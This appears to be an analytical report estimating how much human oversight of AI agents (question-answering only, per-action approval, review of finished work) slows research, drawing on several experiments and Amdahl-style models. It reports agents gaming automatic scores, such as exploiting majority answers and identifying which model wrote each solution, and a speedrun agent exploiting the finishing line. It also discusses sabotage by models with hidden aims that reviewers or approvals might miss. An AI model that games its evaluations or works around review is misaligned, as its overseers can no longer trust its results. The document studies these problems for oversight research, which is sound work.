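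A reader can check whether a cited paper exists in under a minute, but checking whether it supports the claim takes longer. At three minutes each, checking 40 citations takes two hours, which is little compared with the 27 hours saved in the British comparison but a lot compared with an afternoon's search. It takes even longer to catch a tool's mistake when it wrongly reports that a paper doesn't cover something. Claude 2 once reported that a study didn't cover the UK because the paper mentioned the UK only in a footnote, and the researchers had to go through the paper themselves to discover the mistake.

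Tools such as OpenScholar and PaperQA2 search papers and write an answer with citations. Their developers mainly tested how accurate the answers were and whether the cited papers supported them, so the results don't show how much time researchers save. In a small test of this approach, Egan and colleagues gave ChatGPT 4, connected to Consensus, a 350-word brief and asked it to go straight to conclusions. They found the answer sensible but too general to act on.

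### A system that runs most of a review

otto-SR, which Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues built in 2025, does much more of the work itself. A person uploads the results of a search. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then converts the papers to text, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens them, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high extracts the data. In the arrangement that its developers tested, people reviewed finished work.

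*Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that its system, otto-SR, reproduced and updated 12 reviews in two days, which would traditionally have taken about 12 work-years. The reviews came from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* notes that the comparison assumes one year of work per review. *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes Justin Clark of Bond University, who told *Nature* that the system did only two of the big tasks. It didn't design the review, search for studies, judge their risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results, all of which are included in the 12 work-years.

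The evidence on accuracy is more impressive. In a revised version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues report that otto-SR had a recall of 96.7% in screening, against 81.7% for human researchers with graduate-level training. In data extraction, it was 93.1% accurate, against 79.7% for the humans. The revised version also has the system assess risk of bias, which answers part of Clark's objection. Across the 12 Cochrane reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers had found 64.

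Two people reviewed every disagreement between otto-SR and the original reviews, and two verified the screening and extraction behind the new meta-analyses. A realistic estimate of the speedup would have to include their hours. They could check only the disagreements because experts had already done these reviews. A new review has no earlier results to compare against, so people would have to check a sample or check everything.

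If other users get similar accuracy, checking every item will be hard to justify as a way of catching ordinary mistakes. But these figures are little reassurance against a model that misleads people on purpose, because it could be right 93% of the time and still be wrong about the one study that mattered.

### What this adds to a whole research project

Suppose literature work takes 15% of a project's time and AI makes it three times as fast. Literature work then takes 5% of the original time and everything else still takes 85%, so the whole project becomes 1/(0.85 + 0.05) = 1.11 times as fast. The 15% is an assumption, and the true share surely varies widely between fields and people. A threefold speedup is also well above what most of the timed studies found, although they used older models. The table shows the effect of changing both numbers.

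| Share of time spent on literature | Work 1.3 times as fast | Three times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 15% | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| 30% | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.43 |

The speedup on everyday searches could be larger than in these medical studies, because there is less to check. Most research doesn't need a systematic review. Someone looking for three good papers on a method can open all three and see whether they help, and it doesn't matter much if the AI missed a fourth.

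The calculation also leaves out any benefit from reading more. Systematic reviews usually require too many resources to do for the introduction of an ordinary paper, as *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* notes, so researchers do a quicker search. If AI makes thorough searches practical, they may discover that someone has already run the experiment they were planning. That could save them months, but the saving wouldn't show up in measurements of how long people take to fill in a table.

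## Experiments that compare assistants, agents and people working alone

Limiting AI to an assistant's role would slow work only slightly if people got nearly as much done with assistants as with agents. Most studies compare AI with no AI, so they don't measure the difference between assistants and agents. In one early experiment, the same people used both kinds of tool and solved more than twice as many problems with the agent. Other experiments compared human researchers with agents working alone. The agents did well on some problems that a program could score, but badly on two open-ended questions that experts had to judge.

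### A copilot and an agent in the same hands

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub Copilot with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. In April and May 2025, 20 students worked for 40 minutes with each tool, in random order. Before the study, all of them used Copilot at least once a week and had never used an agent.

The models were similar in both conditions. OpenHands ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Copilot users could choose the same model or a competing one for their chats. The main difference was who did the work between prompts. With Copilot, participants asked for code, then set up the software and ran the code themselves. OpenHands did most of this work itself, and participants inspected the result and asked for changes.

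| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
| Participant's own time on correct solutions | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time on correct solutions, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

Participants were twice as fast with the agent when counting only their own time (25.1/12.5 = 2.0). In total elapsed time they were slightly slower (25.1/27.9 = 0.90), because the agent was working for more than half of it. The twofold speedup therefore only helps people who can do something useful while the agent works, and one participant complained of just sitting there.

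With 20 participants, the two percentages correspond to five correct solutions with Copilot and 12 with OpenHands. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but the times come from very few people and from partly different tasks, since nobody solved either data-analysis problem with Copilot. Three of the four researchers worked at All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands.

The researchers chose tasks from agent benchmarks that existing agents had failed to solve alone. People working with the OpenHands agent solved 60% of them, which suggests that the people contributed something, though OpenHands may also have been better than the agents that had failed. Because the tasks were selected this way, it is hard to apply the 60% to ordinary programming.

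Just over half of participants also said they understood Copilot's output better than OpenHands's, and one had to ask OpenHands whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Understanding matters for proposals that rely on people to catch sabotage, because a reviewer who can't follow an agent's changes is unlikely to notice a harmful one.

This is the closest published test of what people lose when they have to use an assistant instead of an agent, but both tools are now far out of date and the participants were new to agents. Because nobody worked without AI, the test also can't show what share of AI's total benefit people kept when they used Copilot.

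### Research problems that a program can score

In an experiment at Anthropic, agents did far better than two human researchers on a problem in AI oversight. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. A small model labels some examples, making many mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. The aim is to get the larger model to perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measure success as:

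gap recovered = (larger model's score − small model's score) / (score with correct labels − small model's score)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right, and the larger one would get 80% right after learning from correct labels. Recovering 23% of the gap means a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% means 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. If the two people worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, their time cost about $16,800, so the agents' better result didn't come from spending much more. But the people were tuning known methods to get a baseline, while the agents could invent new ones and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked.

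Some agents used that freedom to cheat. On a set of maths problems, they found that the most common answer was usually right, which let them score well without solving the oversight problem. On coding problems, they worked out which model had written each solution and which models tended to be correct. Wen and colleagues therefore based the main comparison on a third dataset, which records people's preferences between chatbot answers.

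The agents' best method also worked on the maths and coding data, but another of their methods failed on the coding data. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could be due to chance. The team suspects its own implementation was at fault, but if the method works only on small models, it is much less useful than the 97% result implies.

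*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a later experiment with more people and more problems. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train away ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. Benchmarks scored each method, and a separate check rejected methods that made the model noticeably less capable.

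Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. At the reported rate of $4 per agent-hour, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding hardware, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

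The agents had an advantage in this comparison, though. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing any scores and couldn't improve it, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each behaviour and kept the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the result. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of three points, the top one would look about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest having agents search through many methods and people refine the promising ones.

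The agents' methods still worked on a benchmark the agents never saw, where the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten behaviours. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that particular score, while Anthropic's training has to produce good behaviour far more broadly.

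### What agents and people achieve for the same money

Agents did much worse on a problem that people had already worked on for two years. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR (2026) compared the further improvements that agents and people could make for the same money.

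It calls its measure the "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending at which people catch up with agents and beyond which they are better value. Agents usually make quick progress at first and then run out of ideas, while people improve more steadily.

METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. An AI model's estimates of the work behind each record gave a similar figure. METR then ran six AI models as agents with budgets of up to $10,000 each. Their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest.

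Opus 4.8 improved the training time by about 1.5% in total. People would achieve that for about $3,750, and about 4% for the full $10,000. Running experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs, so a more economical setup could make the agents much cheaper. But it wouldn't help them find more improvements, and METR expects it to change the horizon only slightly.

The estimated cost of human work affects the horizon more. If a 1% improvement takes $10,000 of human work, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400, and if it takes $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. METR thinks it probably underestimated human effort, because contributors drew on published research and on long conversations that nobody timed. The human benchmark also includes some AI work, because at least one earlier record was AI-generated.

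The maintainer of the speedrun judged that he could merge about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement, or roughly 0.9%. He rejected the rest mainly because it relied on tricks that exploited the exact finishing line. He described most of the agents' changes as fiddling with settings and thought they would be less useful for other models. He praised one GPT-5.5 change that made the program load its data faster.

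A program can score the NanoGPT speedrun as easily as it can score Wen and colleagues' oversight problem, so ease of measurement doesn't fully explain when agents beat people. The amount of earlier work probably matters too. METR estimates that people had put 1,650 hours into the speedrun, while the agents in the oversight experiment only had to beat one week of work by two people. The models also matter, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

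Agents can be valuable even when they do worse than people on the full budget. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for its first $1,000 and another 0.5% for the next $9,000, while people find 0.4% for every $1,000. For $10,000, agents alone achieve 1.5% and people alone achieve 4%. A team that spends $1,000 on the agent and $9,000 on people achieves 4.6%, as long as they find different improvements. METR expects people and agents together to beat either alone if people use AI efficiently, but it didn't test this, and its early-2025 trial showed that people don't always use AI efficiently.

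### Open-ended questions, graded by experts

Much research has no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data in a table differ from the data a model learned from.

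For each question, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model and a further budget for computing. One or two of the original paper's authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission. They gave one of the agent's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents were technically capable. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those the human researchers had started with, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. In the personas project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

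The agents also made poor use of criticism. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats or narrowing claims, but they needed to redesign the experiment or start again. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

A person directing the work might have corrected some of these mistakes with little effort. A researcher who looked in after five hours could have taken a few minutes to tell the agent to use a larger dataset before dropping its hypothesis. Instead, the agent went on for days in the wrong direction. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this kind of supervision, so it isn't clear how much it would have improved the papers.

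The result comes from only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach after spending months on the same questions. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, so the model and tools probably weren't the main cause. The experiment shows that these agents fell short of a high standard, but it didn't test whether human researchers could have met that standard with the same question and only six days.

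### Who sets the problem and who scores it

| Experiment | Who chose the problem | Who or what scored the work | How easily success could be measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The researchers | A program with hidden answers | Easily, as a single number |
| Chen and colleagues | The researchers, who also chose the benchmarks | Programs and AI judges | Fairly easily, but benchmarks are only a proxy for good behaviour |
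| METR | A volunteer project with fixed rules | A timer, plus the maintainer's opinion | Easily, after many repeated runs |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of the original papers | Authors of the same papers | With difficulty, through expert judgement |

People chose the problem in all four experiments, even when agents worked alone. In the first three, people had also devised a numerical measure of success before the agents began. Wen and colleagues think that designing such measures is becoming the main constraint on alignment research, because agents can increasingly do the rest.

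That work may be hard to finish. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to supervise. Agents could therefore produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. If so, the experiments with automatic scoring overstate how much safety research agents could do alone, because those experiments only cover problems where errors lower the score.

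Anthropic's internal data show a similar contrast between fixed goals and judgement. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made the code run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

Anthropic also tested judgement, using 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had gone off course. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. In 64% of cases, another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice. For Opus 4.5, the figure was 51%. The improvement is interesting, but the 64% figure is little evidence of who has better judgement overall, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where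 the person had chosen badly.

### Whether human direction helped the agents

Two of these experiments also varied how much guidance the agents received. Wen and colleagues compared nine agents that each had a different starting direction with nine that had none. The agents with assigned directions improved faster and reached a better final score. The agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few similar approaches.

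But telling the agents how to work often made them perform worse. In early tests, Wen and colleagues found that a workflow set by people limited what the agents could try. This weakly supports the idea that people slow the work less by choosing a direction than by controlling every step, though the team describes these tests only briefly.

Chen and colleagues found no benefit from human direction. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. These agents were newer, and they all read a shared survey of earlier research, so they may already have had enough good ideas.

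This comes closest to testing agents alone against agents directed by people, but the people gave very little direction. A person supplied one idea at the start and never looked at the results. The agent had to try the idea first and could then abandon it. In practice, a researcher who directs an agent can notice a suspicious result or stop a hopeless line of work. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment handled those decisions badly.

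### How much AI companies delegate

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, estimates that the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude models made the ratings behind this estimate, and they may misjudge how much the people contributed.

The 26% is a share of work, which doesn't directly give a speedup. If it were a share of people's old working time, the work Claude leads now took them no time, and AI gave them no other help, they would work 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. But supervising Claude takes time, and some of the work it leads may be work nobody would otherwise have done. Staff told METR that AI sped up the company's research mainly by assisting them, so most of the gain probably came from work that people still led.

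OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

That suggests agents working alone would have completed far fewer of those tasks. But an intervention could be one line of advice or an hour of debugging, so the figure doesn't show how much human time the agents saved. Likewise, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday describes how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

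### The three-way experiment that nobody seems to have run

The most useful experiment would give the same research task to three groups: people with an AI that only answers questions, people who direct agents and review their work, and agents alone. No published study appears to have done this. The Copilot experiment compared two of these arrangements, but on short programming tasks. The research experiments mostly compared agents alone with people whose use of AI was limited or incidental.

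Results for agents alone and people alone don't determine how long people with an assistant would take. If agents finish a task in four hours and people without AI take 40, people with an assistant might take 35 hours or ten. Limiting AI to answering questions, instead of letting agents do the task, would lose much more time in the first case. METR also says that comparing people with and without AI on a problem like NanoGPT would be very informative but hard to organise.

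Researchers could build on METR's fixed-task pilot from November 2026 by using the same model in every condition and varying what it can do. One group could only ask the model questions, another could let it edit and run code, and in a third condition it would work alone. Some people might still refuse to take part because they could end up without an agent.

An experiment that divided 246 tasks, the number in METR's first trial, among three groups would usually be large enough to detect a 1.3-fold difference in speed between any two of them. This is a rough estimate based on that trial's confidence interval. If each task took a person up to two working days at $150 an hour, the two groups with people would cost at most about $400,000. Research tasks probably vary more than the small programming jobs in METR's trial, so the experiment might need to be larger.

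Scoring the work is harder. Using only tasks that a program can score would favour the agents working alone, so the experiment would also need open-ended questions, graded by experts who don't know which group produced each answer. To measure the benefits of human control as well as its drawbacks, the researchers could plant errors in some of the AI's output and record how often each group catches them.

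## Estimating the speed lost by keeping people in the loop

Without an experiment that times the same research under each degree of human control, any estimate of how much that control slows research must rely on indirect evidence. Under the assumptions below, a research project that would take a year with late-2026 agents working alone might take about 15 to 42 months if AI could only answer questions. If limited computing power slows both arrangements, the range is closer to 14 to 24 months. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much of AI's benefit remains when it can only answer questions.

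### The cost of a limit

Let A be the pace of research with the AI help that a limit permits, and B the pace with full delegation, both as multiples of the pace without AI. Let T be the number of months a project takes with full delegation. Then:

share of speed lost = 1 − A/B

delay in months = T(B/A − 1)

If the permitted help doubles the pace of work and full delegation would triple it, the limit reduces speed by a third. A project that would take 12 months with full delegation then takes 18. The share of speed lost is easy to confuse with the increase in time, but losing half the speed doubles the time, and losing two thirds triples it.

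Only the ratio B/A matters, so the pace without AI cancels out, which helps because METR had trouble finding developers who would work without AI. An experiment would measure the ratio directly if it gave everyone the same model but gave the model more freedom in some groups than in others.

Pace has to mean usable research. If agents run twice as many experiments and half of them are worthless, B hasn't risen.

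### Amdahl's law

Most limits leave part of the work to people. Let h be the share of the original work that stays at human speed, measured by the time it took before AI, and suppose AI makes the rest g times as fast. A job that used to take one month now takes h months for the human part and (1 − h)/g months for everything else, so:

speed factor = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/g)

This is the earlier rule for a fixed mix of tasks. It is known as Amdahl's law after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The speed factor never exceeds 1/h, however large g becomes.

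Suppose a limit on delegation leaves people with 30% of the original work, while full delegation leaves them with 10% because someone still has to set the goal and read the result.

| Speed of the AI part (g) | Pace with the limit (h = 0.3) | Pace with delegation (h = 0.1) | B/A | Delay to a 12-month project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.82 | 1.18 | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 2.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 | 6.9 months |
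| 10 | 2.70 | 5.26 | 1.95 | 11.4 months |
| Unlimited | 3.33 | 10 | 3 | 24 months |

When AI only doubles the speed of its part, that part takes more than half the time under either arrangement, so the limit slows the work only a little. When AI is ten times as fast, the human part takes most of the time. The slowdown from a fixed limit therefore grows as AI improves, up to the ratio of the two human shares.

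A developer who wanted to keep the slowdown constant would have to loosen the limit as g increased. For projects to take at most 20% longer than with delegation, people could keep 32% of the original work at g = 2, but only 14% at g = 10.

Asking researchers how they spend their time now gives the wrong value for h. With h = 0.1 and g = 10, the human part takes up 0.1/0.19 of the working week, or 53%. Using 53% as h would suggest that AI could never quite double the pace, when it has already multiplied it by five. Cunningham gives a general conversion between time shares before and after AI. For a fixed mix of tasks, it reduces to h = n / (n + (1 − n)g), where n is the share of time that the human part takes now.

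Limits also create new work, such as approving commands and reading an agent's code. If this work takes a share c of the original time, the speed factor falls to 1 / (h + c + (1 − h)/g). In Gartlehner's study of data extraction, a paper took 84 minutes with AI and 125 without, and human work presumably filled most of the 84. So h + c was up to two thirds, and even an instant model would have made the reviewers only about 1.5 times as fast.

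### When people can rearrange their work

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs human work and AI work in fixed proportions, which gives the smallest possible gain. If people can shift toward the work that AI speeds up, Kwa's formula for coding applies here too, with h as the share that stays at human speed:

speed factor = (h + (1 − h)·g^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

Again, σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Using the same human shares of 30% and 10%, the formula gives these values of B/A:

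| Ease of substitution (σ) | g = 2 | g = 10 | g unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.18 | 1.95 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.58 | No upper limit |
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.29 |

At σ = 2, a limit costs little however good AI becomes, because researchers can make up for scarce human work by doing more of what AI makes fast. (At σ = 1 the ratio does keep growing, but it reaches 3 only when g is 243.)

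The row that applies depends on which tasks people keep for themselves. Someone who has too little time to think hard about which experiment to run can sometimes have AI run ten and see which works. But if a person must review every experiment, ten experiments need ten reviews, so no amount of extra AI work can replace the reviewer, and Amdahl's law is about right. A rule that people choose the research questions may therefore slow work much less than a rule that they check every result, even if both tasks take the same share of their time at first.

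### Adding computing power

Researchers also need computers to run their experiments, and an agent can't make the computers faster just by working faster itself. Ryan Greenblatt's rule from Redwood Research, which Tadepalli used to question METR's findings about Anthropic, allows for this:

pace = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The exponents sum to one because Greenblatt assumes that research would go X times as fast if a company's staff worked X times as fast and had X times the compute for experiments. If a developer has the same compute with and without the limit, compute cancels out and the ratio of the two paces is (B/A)^0.55. Greenblatt isn't sure about the exponents and thinks a labour exponent of 0.7 or 0.3 is also somewhat plausible.

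| B/A from labour alone | Labour exponent 0.3 | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 1.95 | 1.22 | 1.44 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 1.83 | 2.16 |

With his preferred exponent, the 12-month project at g = 10 is delayed by about five months instead of 11.

Whether extra labour can make up for scarce compute at all may matter even more. Greenblatt's rule assumes a moderate degree of substitution, though he accepts that the true degree may be lower. If the ease of substitution between labour and compute were one half instead of one, with the same weights, the ratio at g = 10 would fall from 1.44 to 1.18, and it would never exceed 1.22, however fast the AI became. Anyone who thinks experiments are the main constraint on research should therefore expect limits on AI to slow research only slightly.

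A simpler way to allow for limited compute is to treat the time spent waiting for training runs as fixed. If that waiting took up a fifth of the original project, Amdahl's law gives a ratio of 1.49 at g = 10, close to the 1.44 from Greenblatt's rule. Both corrections are for the same constraint, so applying them together would count it twice.

Greenblatt uses "labour" to mean how fast each person works, not how many people there are. He thinks ten times the staff would be worth much less than the same staff working ten times as fast. Someone who has to approve every action can't easily supervise several agents at once, so much of what she loses is extra workers in parallel. Putting the whole loss into his rule therefore probably overstates the slowdown.

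A developer could also make up for the lost speed with more compute. To offset a ratio of 1.44, it would need about 2.3 times as much. Kwa says that compute is tripling every year, so that increase would take about nine months. But rivals are buying compute too, so a developer whose compute grows only as fast as theirs would stay behind.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a smaller overall effect for spring 2026. Todd reports Greenblatt's estimate that researchers had become around 1.6 times as productive, and estimates that this would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt reaches the same answer in two steps. He first calculates that multiplying labour by 1.6 makes research about 1.3 times as fast. He then lowers the figure because he attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which don't depend on how fast researchers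 work. An estimate for alignment should leave out the second step, because a larger training run makes a model more capable without necessarily making it safer.

### Compute in alignment research

Greenblatt suggested his exponents for research that improves AI models. No published study seems to have estimated them for alignment research, and that research varies so much that a single pair of exponents may not be useful. For example, LawZero's formal safety case is largely mathematics and needs little compute, while testing whether an oversight method works on a frontier model may need a lot.

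If a project needs almost no compute, the full labour ratio applies, which is 1.95 at g = 10. If compute matters more than Greenblatt thinks, because safety teams have to queue for their company's machines, the ratio could be as low as 1.22. Wen and colleagues' agents made rapid progress on small models for about $18,000, which suggests that some alignment research is cheap. But one of the best methods did little for a production model, and the team could find that out only by training one.

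If alignment research depends less on compute than the research that makes AI more capable, the same limit would slow it more, which would be bad for safety. With a labour exponent of 0.8 for alignment, the ratio at g = 10 is 1.70, compared with 1.44 for other AI research. The gap would be wider if developers applied the limit only to alignment research, where a model with hidden aims could do the most damage. Alignment projects would then take 1.7 times as long, while other research went ahead at full speed.

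### Estimates by degree of human control

The next table gives rough values of B/A for one researcher's work with late-2026 models, before adjusting for compute. A value of 2 means the work takes twice as long as it would if the AI worked without review. An asterisk marks a value that no study supports.

| Degree of human control | Evidence that bears on it | Low | High | What the values assume |
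|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only answers questions | Copilot compared with an agent; timed literature reviews; Anthropic's code output | 1.2* | 3.5 | Low: reviewed agents make a researcher 1.55 times as fast, answers alone 1.25 times, and dropping review gains nothing. High: reviewed agents give 2.5, answers alone give nothing, and dropping review gives a further 1.4 |
| A person approves each action | No study* | 1.2* | 2.0* | An agent can do half the day's work and asks for 200 approvals, which take 5 or 60 seconds each |
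| A person reviews finished work | The company that let more code through unreviewed; agents' rejected research papers | 1.0 | 1.4 | Low: people have to redo what they would have saved by not reviewing. High: close reading nearly halves code output, and coding is half of research |
| AI works without review | None needed | 1 | 1 | This is the arrangement that the others are compared with |

None of these values comes from METR's early-2025 slowdown, which concerned much weaker tools.

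The high value for answering questions is probably an overestimate. It uses Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for coding agents at Anthropic and assumes that all of that gain would be lost without agents. But a researcher could still ask a 2026 model to write a whole program and then run it herself.

The low value may well be too low. The 1.55 is Greenblatt's low-confidence guess about Anthropic's staff in spring 2026, and the 1.25 comes from the slower end of the timed literature tasks, not from whole research projects. The blogger Zvi notes that Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below what METR found at Anthropic. If Greenblatt was also too cautious about researchers' productivity, agents add more speed than this row shows.

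The experiment with Copilot and OpenHands can't narrow the range much. Based on its timings, a limit would have slowed the students by a factor of about 2 if they had useful work to do while the agent ran, and not at all if they didn't.

The values for approving each action come from a hypothetical researcher who spends four hours a day on work that an agent can do in 30 minutes, and four hours on work that it can't do. If the agent worked without review while she did the rest, she would finish in four hours. If it instead asks permission for 200 actions and she has to wait at the screen, the agent's share takes 47 minutes at five seconds per approval, so the day's work takes 4.8 hours, or 1.2 times as long. At a minute per approval, the agent's share takes nearly four hours, about as long as doing it by hand.

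Five seconds is enough to notice a command that deletes a folder, but not to follow what 80 lines of new code do, so approvals are quick only when they check very little. A developer could save time by having the agent ask only about risky actions, but then someone has to decide in advance which actions are risky, and a model with hidden aims might do damage through actions that don't need approval.

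The high estimate of the speed lost to reviewing finished work comes from the company that told its engineers to double their output. If it had kept its old share of requests with written comments, output per developer might have grown to only 1.1 times its earlier level instead of 2.09 times, a ratio of 1.9. Under Kwa's square-root formula, 1.9 times as much code produces 1.4 times as much research. This estimate errs on the high side because it assumes that reviewers had already reached their limit and that the code they skipped caused no problems.

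The true ratio for reviewing finished work could also be below 1, meaning that people would finish sooner by staying involved. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, delegation was slower if a few minutes of direction would have gotten the agents' rejected papers accepted.

Greenblatt's rule reduces the high values from 3.5 to 2.0 for answering questions, from 2.0 to about 1.5 for approving each action, and from 1.4 to 1.2 for reviewing finished work. These ranges aren't confidence intervals, and the true values could fall outside them.

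### Why human control may have cost little so far

Anthropic roughly doubled how fast its models improved while using AI mainly to assist people, according to the staff METR interviewed. If so, a rule that people must choose the questions and judge the results would have slowed the company very little, because people were already doing both.

AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had overlooked this possibility, and worried that risk could rise earlier than the company expected. But if most of the gain can come before full automation, a developer also gives up less speed by stopping short of it.

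The possible loss also has a limit. As long as the permitted help is no worse than no help, A is at least 1, so B/A can't exceed B. If AI makes overall progress only 1.2 times as fast, as Todd estimated for spring 2026, a company that banned AI from its research altogether would take at most 20% longer. By November, METR and Anthropic both had higher estimates, so the possible loss had grown. But a company that still lets people use AI freely under review should lose much less than the total gain from AI.

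This argument works well for reviewing finished work but badly for answering questions. The assistance METR's sources described probably included agents that wrote code and ran experiments for hours. Anthropic says its engineers now mostly direct Claude and review its code instead of writing their own. If AI could only answer questions, they would have to go back to writing the code themselves, and the company's progress since the change is little help in estimating how much of the speedup would remain.

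### Why the cost would grow as agents improve

Even if keeping people in the loop sacrifices little speed today, Amdahl's law implies that the loss will grow as agents get faster at the work people hand over. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes interviews about an extreme case, in which researchers imagined a company with AI workers that could do anything a person can do at a computer, 30 times as fast. The researchers then estimated how much sooner they would have finished one of their own past projects, which had taken at least a month.

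With g = 30 and the human shares used earlier, work is 7.7 times as fast under full delegation and 3.1 times as fast under the limit, a ratio of 2.5. Greenblatt's rule reduces this ratio to about 1.65. The ratio would be larger if the human share under delegation were below 10%, which is possible because the workers in Forethought's scenario need no human help.

These ratios also describe only a single moment. In AI research, faster work produces better AI, which can speed up the next round of work. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates the effect of automating AI research even if this feedback isn't strong enough to keep progress accelerating on its own. It assumes that compute keeps growing at a constant exponential rate, and one of its two sources of extra speed is faster growth in the number and quality of researchers. A developer that keeps 30% of the work at human speed can't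 benefit fully from that growth, because it can never work more than 3.3 times as fast as it would without AI.

Anthropic's expectations support the view that the gap will widen. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic based that decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model itself probably hadn't met the threshold.

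But the prediction depends on what agents get better at. If they become 30 times as fast at coding but no better at noticing a meaningless result, developers will have good reasons to keep people in charge of judgement even without a rule. The human share might also shrink, because better tools could let a person review in five minutes what now takes an hour. That would reduce the speed lost to the limit even as g rises. But if the tool is another AI, people have to trust that AI instead, and the protection may be weaker than it looks.

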